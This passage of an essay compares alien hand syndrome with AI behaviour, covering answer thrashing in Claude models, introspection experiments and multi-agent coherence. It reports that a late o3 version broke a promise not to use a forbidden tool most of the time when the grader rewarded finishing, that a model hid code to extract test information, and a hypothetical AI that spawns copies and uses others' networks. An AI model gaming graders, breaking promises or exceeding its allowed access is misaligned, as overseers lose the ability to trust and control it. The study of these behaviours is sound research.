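The contrast itself is also uncertain because, according to Mark, nobody has systematically asked people with utilization behaviour and similar disorders whether their acts feel alien. Diagnosis could create some of the difference, since a patient who grabs things and complains about it will probably be diagnosed with alien hand, while one who doesn't complain may receive another diagnosis. Doctors don't apply this rule strictly, though. The table compiled by Moghib and colleagues includes a 60-year-old man whose right hand made picking movements that he did not perceive as alien.

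### When a healthy person's hand takes over

Pacherie thought that healthy people accept their slips because they can stop them as soon as they notice. Two years later, Allan Cheyne, Jonathan Carriere and Daniel Smilek tested what happens when people can't stop their slips. Jarrett (2009) describes the experiment in *Simulating anarchic hand syndrome in the lab*.

Sixteen people watched digits from 1 to 9 appear on a screen. They had to press the M key with the right hand for every digit except 3, which appeared rarely. For a 3, they had to press Z with the left hand. They got the 3s wrong about 35% of the time, and often had the odd experience of knowing they should use the left hand while watching the right one press M.

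After each of these errors, they rated how much control they and the hand had each had, and they tended to rate the hand's control higher. They also said that its behaviour surprised and annoyed them, as patients often say of an alien hand. Cheyne and his colleagues concluded that an automatic act feels alien when it continues while the person is already intending something else. This would explain why brushing one's teeth without thinking doesn't feel alien.

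The experiment's question may have suggested the answer, because few people would think of rating how much control their hand had unless a researcher asked. A rating is also milder than a patient's conviction, after months of trouble, that her hand is against her. But the healthy participants did rate the hand as having more control, and this happened within a fraction of a second.

If healthy people can have this feeling, it can't prove that there is a second agent. A defender could answer that everyone has two agents and that a slip reveals the other one. This answer is unattractive because the slip involved the right hand, which is controlled by the left hemisphere, usually the one that speaks. The hand seemed to act for itself even though no separate hemisphere was moving it.

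Prior belief can produce a stronger version of the same mistake. Moore and Fletcher mention the fashion for table-turning, in which people sat round a table with their hands on it and felt as if spirits were moving it. In 1853, Michael Faraday used force sensors to show that the sitters were pushing it themselves. They were sincere, but because they expected a spirit, they didn't recognise the movements as their own. A patient who already suspects that something has got into her hand may be in a similar position.

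### Intended movements that don't feel intended

If the feeling of a foreign will revealed a second agent, it should be absent when the patient moves the hand on purpose. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues tested this in *Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*. Their patient was LX, a 26-year-old woman. Since a stroke in the right parietal lobe, her left hand had taken food out of her supermarket trolley and sometimes seemed to strangle her at night.

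LX and eight healthy people each put their left hand behind a curtain and watched a life-sized video of that hand. Each condition lasted 90 seconds. Afterwards they rated statements about whether they had controlled the hand they saw, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

| What the person did | What the person saw | Healthy people's sense of agency | LX's compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
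| Lifted and lowered a finger | The finger moving, live | Strong | Lower |
| Lifted and lowered a finger | A recording of the hand at rest | Very low | Higher |
| Kept the hand still | A recording of the finger moving | Very low | Slightly higher |
| Rested while the experimenter moved the finger with a string | The finger moving, live | Low | About the same |

LX's ratings stayed between −0.5 and +1 throughout. Even when she intended to lift her finger, lifted it and saw it lift, she had little feeling of having done it. Nobody else could plausibly have made that movement, so a weak sense of agency can accompany an act that is plainly the patient's own.

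Her result also counts against the idea that a hand feels foreign only when it fails to do what the patient intends, because hers did what she intended. She had lost the sense of position in her left fingers, wrist and elbow, so a comparator would have had little feedback from the arm to compare. That may be enough to explain her weak sense of agency.

Jenkinson and colleagues acknowledge that they used few questions and trials, and that a statement about control is ambiguous because it could mean that LX was able to control the hand or that she was controlling it. They didn't test her right hand, which would have shown whether the problem was confined to the left. LX never denied to doctors that her left hand was hers, but she gave it low ownership ratings in all four conditions, so the ratings did add something that interviews had missed.

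*The medial frontal-prefrontal network for altered awareness and control of action* (Wolpe, Moore and colleagues, 2013) used a measure that doesn't depend on how a patient describes the hand. When people press a button and a tone follows, they judge the press to be later than it was and the tone earlier. This effect, called intentional binding, doesn't normally occur when something else moves the person's finger.

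Ten people with corticobasal syndrome and 16 healthy people watched a fast-moving clock hand and pressed a button whenever they liked. In some blocks, a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. Participants reported where the clock hand had been at the press or at the tone. The researchers compared these reports with those given when a press or a tone occurred alone.

| Hand | Shift in the judged time of the press | Shift in the judged time of the tone |
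|---|---|---|
| Healthy people, both hands | 23 ms later | 56 ms earlier |
| Patients' better hand | 40 ms later | 64 ms earlier |
| Patients' worse hand | 153 ms later | 35 ms earlier |

Patients with more alien limb symptoms in the worse hand had larger shifts in the judged time of the press (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match). This seems odd because researchers usually take stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

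Wolpe and colleagues explain the shift by the reliability of the patient's information. The brain estimates the time of the press from two cues, the press and the tone, and weights each by its reliability. When its information about the press is poor, it relies more on the tone, which makes the estimate later. As a rough illustration, if the estimate is a weighted average of two moments 250 milliseconds apart, a shift of 23 milliseconds implies a weight of about 9% for the tone, and a shift of 153 milliseconds implies about 61%. Their data support this explanation, because patients whose judgements of a press by itself varied more tended to have larger shifts (a correlation of 0.65).

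These were movements the patients chose to make. So the brain can have poor information about its own voluntary acts, much more for one hand than the other, and this is associated with more alien limb symptoms. We can explain all of this without a second agent. But the shift was just as closely related to trouble with learned gestures, so it isn't specific to a hand that feels foreign. Most of the questions in the alien limb score were also about things other than whether the hand feels foreign, such as whether it rises or copies the other hand.

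### The precuneus

Some researchers have tried to find where the brain produces the foreign feeling. The damage in alien hand varies in location between patients, so they look for a region that all the damaged places connect to. For each patient, they use a map of connections in healthy brains to see which regions normally work together with the damaged ones.

Darby, Joutsa and colleagues used this method in *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will* and found that the injuries that had caused an alien limb fell within a network connected to the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. *Network Localization of Alien Limb in Patients with Corticobasal Syndrome* (2020) applied a similar method to shrinkage of the cortex. According to Mark, the 16 patients with an alien limb had shrinkage in areas connected to the precuneus, unlike the 25 without one. The network also matched one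 that other researchers had linked to the sense of agency in healthy people.

Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, found something similar when they scanned one patient while his hands moved. The precuneus was active when his alien hand moved against his will and when he moved it deliberately, but not when he moved the healthy hand. He said that moving the alien hand on purpose took a lot of effort and concentration. Like LX's ratings, this suggests that something is wrong even when the hand does what its owner wants.

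The method that links scattered injuries to one region has recently been criticized. According to VU Amsterdam, Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues found that many studies using it arrive at almost identical networks, whatever the disorder. Others defend it, including Siddiqi, a researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, who put the method through strict statistical tests meant to make it fail and found that its results did depend on the condition. The criticism applies less to the comparison of 16 patients with 25 than to most studies. Both groups had the same syndrome and the researchers used the same map for both, so a method that gave the same result for everyone shouldn't have separated them.

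Even if the finding holds, it concerns patients who had an alien limb, not patients who said that someone else was moving it. In the questionnaire study, these two groups differed greatly in size. The precuneus might be involved in the feeling of foreign control, or in any movement that the patient didn't intend. Its location wouldn't show how many agents there are in either case.

### When the patient feels nothing foreign

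A patient's sense of a foreign will could be some evidence of a second agent, even though it sometimes occurs without one, if it were more common in people who had two agents, but the available cases suggest the reverse. Split-brain subjects are the best candidates for having a second agent, and Schechter reports that they never say "She did it". The people who do talk this way have mostly had strokes or degenerative diseases that leave the hemispheres at least partly connected.

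This doesn't show that split-brain subjects have only one agent, since the speaking hemisphere may have no access to the other's decisions. It may even claim those decisions as its own, as it does when it makes up reasons for what the left hand has done, so a patient could sincerely say "I did it" about another agent's act.

So far, doctors have put questions about foreign control only to whichever side can talk. An experimenter could also ask the right hemisphere of a split-brain subject, by showing the words "meant to" and "didn't mean to" only on the left of the screen and having the left hand point to one. If the hand regularly pointed to "meant to" for movements that the speaker disowned, that would be much better evidence of a second agent than anything the speaker says about the hand. The hand might point to "meant to" every time, so the experimenter would need to include movements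 that neither side had made, perhaps by lifting a finger with a string, as Jenkinson and colleagues did.

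## A language model that keeps writing an answer it rejects

The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with its language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes something similar to the complaints of people with an alien hand. During training, the model worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 but kept writing 48. It wrote that its fingers were possessed, and gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic uses the term "answer thrashing" for repeatedly writing a word or answer that the model's own reasoning rejects.

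Nobody recorded Mrs GP's brain activity when her left hand took the ice cream. Researchers can record the activity inside a language model and trace some of the steps that lead to a particular word, so they could look there for the source of the 48 instead of inferring it from the model's behaviour.

### How a model reaches an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it processes all the text so far, including what it has just written, and gives each possible token a probability. Recent models often write a long passage of reasoning before they reply. They process this passage along with the question, so the reasoning can affect the answer.

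The model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, much of it written by people. In later training it attempts problems, and for many of them a program compares its final answer with a stored answer, called a label. If the two match, the attempt gets a reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

A wrong label therefore rewards a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 24, the label is 48, and the model answers 24 in 95 of 100 attempts and 48 in the other five. Only those five earn a reward. No correct calculation leads to 48, so training most easily strengthens a direct link between this problem and the number 48. The model can still do the arithmetic, because it needs arithmetic for many other problems.

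### The transcript

The problem is to find the area of a triangle, which the model writes as S. The model derives −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model writes 48, with a tick and a remark that this is interesting. It then checks the multiplication and gets 24, but on the next line it gives 48 as its final answer.

The model then writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and goes on alternating between 24 and 48. It apologises for the confusion, writes 48 again, and objects in capital letters that the answer is 24. It suggests that a demon has possessed it and that it should just accept 48 and move on. Eventually it writes that it will type 48 in its response "BECAUSE CLEARLY MY FINGERS ARE POSSESSED". The response correctly derives S = 24 and then gives the area as 48.

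The model wrote 24 several times, often immediately after rejecting a 48, so whatever produced the 48 didn't completely block the correct answer.

The last 48 also differs from the earlier ones because the model had written beforehand that it would give that answer. This is like a patient who stops pulling a drawer open and lets her left hand shut it. The earlier 48s are therefore better examples of an unwanted act.

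### Where the 48 came from

Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with wrong labels, including this one. Training had rewarded the model more for answering 48 than 24.

Researchers traced the number inside the model with an attribution graph, a partial map of the internal features that contributed to an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers associate with a concept or tendency. Working back from the 48, they reached a feature they called "say 48", which was already active while the model was processing the problem statement, before it had done any working.

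They also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. When they applied it to a token from the problem statement, its output described a classic geometry problem and included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised a wrong answer, which then conflicted with its correct reasoning. The evidence for this is good, because the wrong label explains why the number was 48, and the early activity makes a simple slip in the multiplication unlikely. But an attribution graph shows only part of what a model computes, and the feature's name, "say 48", is the researchers' interpretation. A more direct test, which Anthropic doesn't report doing, would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model then settled on 24.

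### Memorised sequences

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reported answer thrashing in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts. This was about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about one in 3,000 for the earlier model.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos Preview also thrashed over other things, such as the names of variables in code. Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause it. For example, if nearly all the code a model has learned from calls a counter "count", the model may write "count" even when it is trying to write "total". People make the same kind of mistake. William James described a person who began changing for dinner and ended up ready for bed.

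In most cases Mythos Preview recovered and completed the task or gave the correct answer. Occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list. This avoided the wrong word but left the task undone, much as Della Sala's patient kept her hand still by sitting on it.

Anthropic's later reports track a wider group of behaviours. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, separates outbursts of frustration from sustained uncertainty. Mythos 5 was prone to outbursts during training, whereas the earlier Opus 4.8 had been prone to anxious uncertainty. Anthropic said in June that it was still unsure of the root cause.

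In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 counted responses in which the model committed to an answer and then changed it at least ten times. These never exceeded 4% of the sampled transcripts, compared with more than 10% early in the same stage of Opus 4.8's training. In one, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its answer 30 times. The model hadn't rejected either answer, so this only resembles answer thrashing. It is more like the case of the construction worker who stepped back and forth in a corridor because he wanted both to take a bath and to use the toilet.

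Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that by September the rate of repeated reversals had reached its lowest level so far. Responses with many reversals were three to five times more likely to express distress. Anthropic estimates that only about 1% of the distress came from broken or impossible tasks, and the rest from tasks that were hard or hard to check. If a wrong label counts as a broken task, wrong labels explain very little of this model's distress. They could still explain some of the rare cases in which a model repeats an answer it has rejected.

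In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on these reports, found few surprises in the next model's welfare assessment. The later figures don't list answer thrashing separately, so they don't show whether it has become rarer since April.

### Emotion-related activity

Anthropic also found that an internal feature for panic and anxiety was active in Opus 4.6 during answer thrashing. The feature was also active in many long passages of reasoning that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was active in a relevant context in about 0.5% of training episodes, more than ten times the implied rate of answer thrashing for this model, so it was usually active without answer thrashing.

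A feature for frustration was active in some of the thrashing transcripts. It was also active when the model tried to evaluate an integral, I, and its working led back to I = I. In that case the model wasn't repeating an answer it had rejected, so the feature seems to be related to difficulty in general.

Researchers averaged Mythos Preview's activity over 40 examples of thrashing. Patterns for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while the thrashing continued, and returned to normal when it recovered. Patterns for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse.

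This activity appears to change as the conflict develops, and some of it can occur when the text expresses no distress. But it doesn't show that the model felt anything. A model that has learned how people write after repeated mistakes might represent outrage because an outraged sentence is likely to come next. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to its models at all.

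Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed three instances (separate runs) of the model, some of which had seen drafts of the report. One instance described answer thrashing as a case in which the model's "own computation is being overridden by something external to its reasoning". It added that this would be a candidate for a bad experience if there was anything it was like to be the model.

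An instance has no memory of training episodes, so it was interpreting a description of the behaviour rather than recalling it. Its interpretation is only partly right about the cause, because the 48 came from outside the written reasoning but from inside the model, which had learned it. Similarly, a patient may say her hand has a will of its own even though her own brain is moving it.

### A word that somebody else inserted

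When a model disowns a word, it may be reacting only to the text it has just processed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether the model's earlier internal activity also affects whether it disowns the word.

Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly. He then wrote "bread" where the model's reply should have been, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model typically replied that the word was an accident.

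He then repeated the exchange with one change. He had identified the pattern of activity that the concept of bread produces in the model, and he added it at a point before the reply. The model became more likely to accept "bread" as the word it had intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word had much less effect.

The model judged the same text differently with and without the added pattern, so its judgement must have depended partly on its earlier activity. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable and depend heavily on context. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally showed them best among the models he tested.

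This resembles the comparator account of the feeling of acting, in which a movement feels like one's own if it matches the brain's prediction. The model seems to have compared the word with its own earlier activity, and Lindsey could change its verdict on the word by altering that activity. Desmurget's patients were similarly mistaken when a current in the parietal cortex led them to believe they had moved.

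However, the brain's comparator is supposed to use a copy of the command that produces the movement, whereas Lindsey inserted a concept into the model. His result therefore fits at least as well with Daniel Wegner's theory that people claim an act as their own when they had a matching thought beforehand.

Lindsey's experiment also makes the geometry transcript more puzzling. A "say 48" feature was active before Opus 4.6 wrote 48, so a check against earlier activity should have led the model to accept the number as its own, but it called the number an accident. Perhaps the check doesn't use features of this kind, or Opus 4.6 works differently from the models Lindsey tested.

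A simpler explanation is that the complaint was a response to the visible mismatch in the written working, where a derivation of 24 was followed by the answer 48. An experimenter could test this by inserting 48 into the model's working on a problem for which it had memorised no answer. If complaints about possessed fingers were just as common, they would not be evidence of where the number came from.

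### The hand and the model compared

Anthropic doesn't compare the transcript with alien hand syndrome, but the two have several features in common.

| Feature | People with an alien hand | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | AM meant to steer right | The model wrote that the answer was 24 |
| Captured output | His right hand turned the wheel left | It wrote 48 |
| Failed correction | MA tried to release the examiner's fingers and could not | It corrected the answer to 24 and then wrote 48 again |
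| Talk of an outside force | Goldstein's patient said there was an evil spirit in her hand | It wrote that a demon had possessed it |

The captured output is the closest match. In both cases the act is skilled and complete, but the wrong one. AM's hand turned a steering wheel without trouble, and 48 is a good answer to a question about an area.

The failed corrections are less alike. Mrs GP could use her right hand to stop her left, but the model has only one stream of text, so it can correct 48 to 24 only by writing more. It predicts each token from the text so far, so each new 48, and each complaint about 48, may make the number more likely to appear again. The problem statement also stays in the text throughout, like a cup left within reach of an alien hand.

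Because the model has only one stream, it also can't produce the most striking evidence for a second agent, two hands doing opposite things at the same moment. It can only write the 24 and the 48 one after the other, which is more like Akelaitis's first patient filling a glass with water and then pouring it out.

The model was also undamaged. Training had given it a strong habit and left its arithmetic intact. This resembles the case where a cup triggers grasping so strongly that normal inhibition doesn't stop the hand.

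The closest human comparison may therefore be the volunteers in Cheyne's experiment, who often pressed the usual key while knowing that it was wrong. They had no brain injury, but pressing that key had become automatic.

The talk of possession is the weakest part of the comparison. Mrs GP was describing a hand she could see and feel, but the model has no fingers, so at least that part of its complaint can't accurately describe what went wrong. It learned to write from text by people, who blame their fingers for typing errors and joke about demons. In many thrashing transcripts, Anthropic found activity in a feature for self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping. This suggests the model was partly following a familiar human way of apologising.

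Patients also borrow their words. Goldstein's patient didn't invent the idea of evil spirits, but her hand had seized her by the throat, and that would have been true however she described it. It is much harder to tell whether the model had detected anything beyond a wrong number in its text.

### A habit stronger than the calculation

The traced mechanism favours the view that a learned routine escaped inhibition. The problem statement activated a stored response, and the model wrote it even though its current reasoning contradicted it. The case best fits the version of this view in which the trigger is too strong, since there is no sign that the model had lost its general ability to hold back wrong answers. In Norman and Shallice's model of everyday action, this can happen even when nothing is damaged.

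A second agent pursuing reward could explain why the model would ignore the arithmetic and give 48 as its final answer, since 48 was the answer that earned the reward. But such an agent would not need the model to write 48 in the middle of its working as well, where it presumably earned nothing. Reward is an even less likely explanation for thrashing over the name of a variable, unless training had happened to reward the wrong name.

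The devaluation test that psychologists use on rats could help decide between these explanations. Experimenters could tell the model that the label is now 24 and that 48 will no longer be rewarded. If a process was writing 48 to get the reward and could use this information, it should stop. A habit should continue, as it did in Adams's overtrained rats.

The stored 48 could also be more like a false belief than a habit. The activation oracle's description, that the standard answer is 48, sounds like one. Someone who misremembers the date of a battle may be surprised when a calculation gives a different year, and will check the calculation before deciding which to trust. The model also checked its calculation, got 24, and wrote "Yes, S = 24", but on the next line it gave 48 as the final answer.

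## Whether competing goals make one AI system several agents

Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 because it had memorised a wrong answer, and a model can produce a memorised answer without pursuing any goal. Better evidence of several agents in one AI system would be two processes that each adapt their methods to reach a different goal. Suppose a coding assistant has promised not to edit a certain file. If one process inside it kept finding new ways to edit the file while another kept finding new ways to protect it, "two agents" would at least be a reasonable description.

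It wouldn't be the only reasonable one. Someone on a diet may hide the biscuits and go looking for them an hour later.

### Words and actions that don't match

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the AI company Altera, describes software agents that played the video game Minecraft in groups of ten to more than a thousand. Each agent ran ten modules at once, some of them built on a language model. For example, one module produced speech and another carried out actions in the game.

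An agent's modules can contradict each other when they run in parallel, and Altera says this often happens in groups of agents. In its example, an agent named Bob asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's chat module outputs "Sure thing!" while her action module selects exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Altera compares this incoherence to the conflict between the hands of people whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut.

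Altera's remedy was a single decision-making module, the Cognitive Controller. The other modules write their information to a shared store, and a bottleneck passes only part of it to the controller. The controller makes a high-level decision and broadcasts it to the other modules, which produce words and actions that match it. If it decides that Abby should explore, her speech module should tell Bob that he'll have to wait. Altera also considered producing the words and actions in one step, but thought this would become unworkable for an agent with a face, a gaze and separate limbs to control.

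The pickaxe exchange is an illustration, not an experimental result, but it shows that a system can contradict itself without having two goals. Nothing in Abby was trying to keep the pickaxe from Bob. Each of her modules produced a plausible output that took no account of what the other was doing, and neither was adjusting what it did to reach a goal. The modules also fail Schechter's test, because they exchange information directly through the shared store, and a speech module with no memory of its own would not be a thinker by itself.

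Coherence in this design depends on which modules receive the controller's decision. If the broadcast stopped reaching the action module, Abby's words and actions would again fail to match, although no part of her would have gained an aim. Frith and his colleagues explain the alien hand similarly, as a hand that the patient's intact goals no longer restrain. The comparison therefore favours lost control, rather than a second agent, as the explanation. But coherence doesn't prove that there is only one agent, since a ship's crew that follows its captain acts coherently and is still many people.

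### Pleasing the grader

A model could learn to do whatever the automatic grader in its training rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking and describe a way to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what users and developers want too.

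Two copies of the same model received further training on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles.

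The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), explains why the documents had to describe two parties with conflicting wishes. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. A model that learns only what the grader wants might likewise assume that users want the same thing.

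Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They paired the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more, whichever party opposed it. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little between versions.

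The researchers also tested something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what while the leadership demanded honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
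|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version meets one of the two main criteria for a goal-directed process, because it changed its methods when the way to get the grader's approval changed. It also used information that it had to connect to the task on its own. A routine that only broke promises would not have behaved so differently in the two copies.

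The experiment doesn't test the other main criterion, which is whether the behaviour stops when the outcome loses its value. The documents changed how to win approval, but approval was presumably as attractive as before. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's unintended motivations when doing so takes few resources, with a desire for reward as the leading candidate. An experimenter could apply this by guaranteeing the model full reward whatever it did, much as psychologists let a rat eat its fill. If the model then kept its promises, it had probably been breaking them to get the reward, whereas habit would be a better explanation if it went on breaking them.

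Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. This is good evidence that the model was changing its methods to reach a high score. But it shows only one goal, since no other process appears to have been working to stop it.

### Two goals or a changing balance

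The measurements don't show that the late version of o3 contains one process that serves the grader and another that serves people, with the first winning. Separate influences can add up on the log-odds scale that Højmark and colleagues use for coding style. Suppose the grader's wishes push the model with strength *g* and the leadership's wishes push it the other way with strength *d*. One copy then gets a net push of *g* − *d* towards breaking the promise and the other gets *d* − *g*, so the gap between them is 2(*g* − *d*).

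The late version's rates of 87% and 9% give a gap of about 4.2, compared with about 0.7 for the early version. A gap of 4.2 fits a model that responds only to the grader (*g* = 2.1, *d* = 0) and one that responds strongly to both influences (*g* = 5.1, *d* = 3) equally well. The experiment measures only the difference between the two influences, so it can't show how many goals the model has.

The conflicts without the grader give some evidence against a second process working on the users' behalf. Users' wishes about coding style had hardly more influence than a made-up regulation, and such a process would probably have given them more. This evidence is weak, because few agents would resist much over something as minor as quotation marks.

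The model's written reasoning is also evidence against two agents. In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership treated lying as a failure, but decided that the grader would not pass an honest answer and broke its promise. It considered both parties' wishes in a single chain of reasoning, as a person might weigh a promise against a deadline. In another example, the model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its apparent loyalty to users may be another way to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how often the model reasoned like this.

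Some influences on a model's behaviour don't appear in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Of the cases here, this is the most like a silent hemisphere moving a hand without the speaker's knowledge. But people often fail to mention, or even notice, what influenced them, and we don't count each unnoticed influence as an agent.

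The most cautious interpretation is that training changed the balance between influences on one model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that such a change can happen without anything in the model acting to bring it about. In a deliberately simple simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that did not affect the reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones.

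Suppose a model thinks about the grader in half of its attempts, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, it will think about the grader in 60% of the next batch. The habit becomes more common even though nobody rewarded it directly and no separate agent within the model promoted it.

Even a model that plainly pursued approval might do so as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its other goals. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means. Their evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so it is little help in predicting whether the model would keep pursuing approval after a long interruption.

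### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

Some language models write as if several people were arguing. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied how DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before replying, answered 8,262 problems. They had another language model identify the different perspectives in each passage of reasoning. That model identified seven in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". In one, DeepSeek-R1 proposed new wordings, and in another it objected that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original.

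The judge was reasonably good at telling voices apart. When it was given transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names, its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true numbers (a rank correlation of 0.86). But one novelist can write seven distinct voices, so telling voices apart doesn't show that they have different authors.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles, with 90% of the reward for accuracy and 10% for correct formatting. Disagreement between perspectives became more common anyway, and after 120 rounds of training the model was writing as two characters who called themselves "we". By round 250 it was solving about 58% of the puzzles, up from almost none.

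The voices therefore developed to serve one goal, getting the right answer. When an approach failed, the model as a whole tried another, for instance by suggesting negative numbers. No voice had to do this for a goal of its own. An experimenter could test the voice that objected to "deep-seated" by telling the model that new ideas were now welcome. If the objections stopped, the voice was serving the task, but if it kept finding new ways to protect the original meaning, it would look more like an agent with its own concerns.

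Conflict in these models also seems useful. Strengthening an internal feature linked to surprised remarks such as "Oh!" increased disagreement within a related model's reasoning and raised its accuracy on the puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%. An alien hand that pulls off a stocking doesn't help its owner in a comparable way. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion, and their results don't depend on which is correct.

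### Where one agent ends

Before counting agents, someone has to decide what to include in each system. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will go left once it learns that the cheese has moved. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

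Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Most programs trained by reward stop adapting when training ends, so the training process is part of the agent and the finished program alone generally isn't an agent. The stored 48 fits this account well, since further training could replace it with 24. The late version of o3 fits less well because, although further training taught it new facts about the grader, the model itself used those facts to decide whether to keep or break a promise. Language models can also act on new information in a conversation without retraining. The finished model may therefore pass the test for being an agent in some situations and fail it in others, and a larger agent may include both the model and its training.

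Lawyers need a more practical answer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a homeowner who lets an AI model improve a slow internet connection. The model starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house's connection has been using neighbours' networks, including a defence contractor's. Some of the AIs no longer exist. It isn't obvious whether the original and its copies are one agent or 18.

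Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which connects each action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which divides AIs into "discrete, persistent units with stable, coherent goals". The law needs thick identity because penalties deter an AI only if they fall on whatever pursued the goal. A model, a running copy or a conversation may not be the right unit, since many copies can share a goal and other copies can have competing ones.

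Part of Arbel and colleagues' solution is to create the units. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AIs run, with a secure digital certificate for everything it does. It would own the money and computing power that its AIs need, so the AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to waste their resources and disappear, and the survivors to behave like coherent agents.

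This might well give people someone to sue, but it wouldn't settle how many agents the AI system contains. An ordinary company is one defendant however much its directors disagree. Courts can similarly identify a human defendant by their body. A court could easily identify who should pay for the ice cream that Mrs GP's hand took, whether or not she contained a second agent.

Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, uses alien hand cases to argue that the single self is an illusion. She is a science journalist and graduate student who thinks people should negotiate with advanced AI because they won't be able to control it. In her view, split-brain surgery creates "multiple cognitive agents in one skull", and an alien hand acts with an intent that the speaking self disowns. She regards the speaking self as only one viewpoint in a network that also includes immune cells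 and gut bacteria.

The clinical evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Morris cites de Haan and colleagues for her claim about surgery, but their review left the number of agents open. She also infers intent from how purposeful the hand's movements look, but a triggered routine can look just as purposeful. A person could lack a single self in charge without containing several agents. Morris allows elsewhere in the paper that a single agent can have conflicting drives.

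Psychology ordinarily treats competing goals as belonging to one person. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, points out that people pursue many goals at once and that some can't be reconciled, such as exploring and staying safe, so a person has to select one and hold back the rest. He thinks AI systems should work similarly, because a system with many goals is less likely to pursue a badly chosen one to excess. He suggests designing a single system by modelling its goals as "independent agents co-existing in one decision-making body". An engineer can do this without believing that the finished system contains several agents.

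Muraven's view fits o3 better than Morris's does. Redwood Research likewise describes intended and unintended motivations as stronger or weaker parts of one AI. To justify counting two agents, someone would have to show that each motivation came with its own beliefs and plans.

### Limits of the comparison with patients

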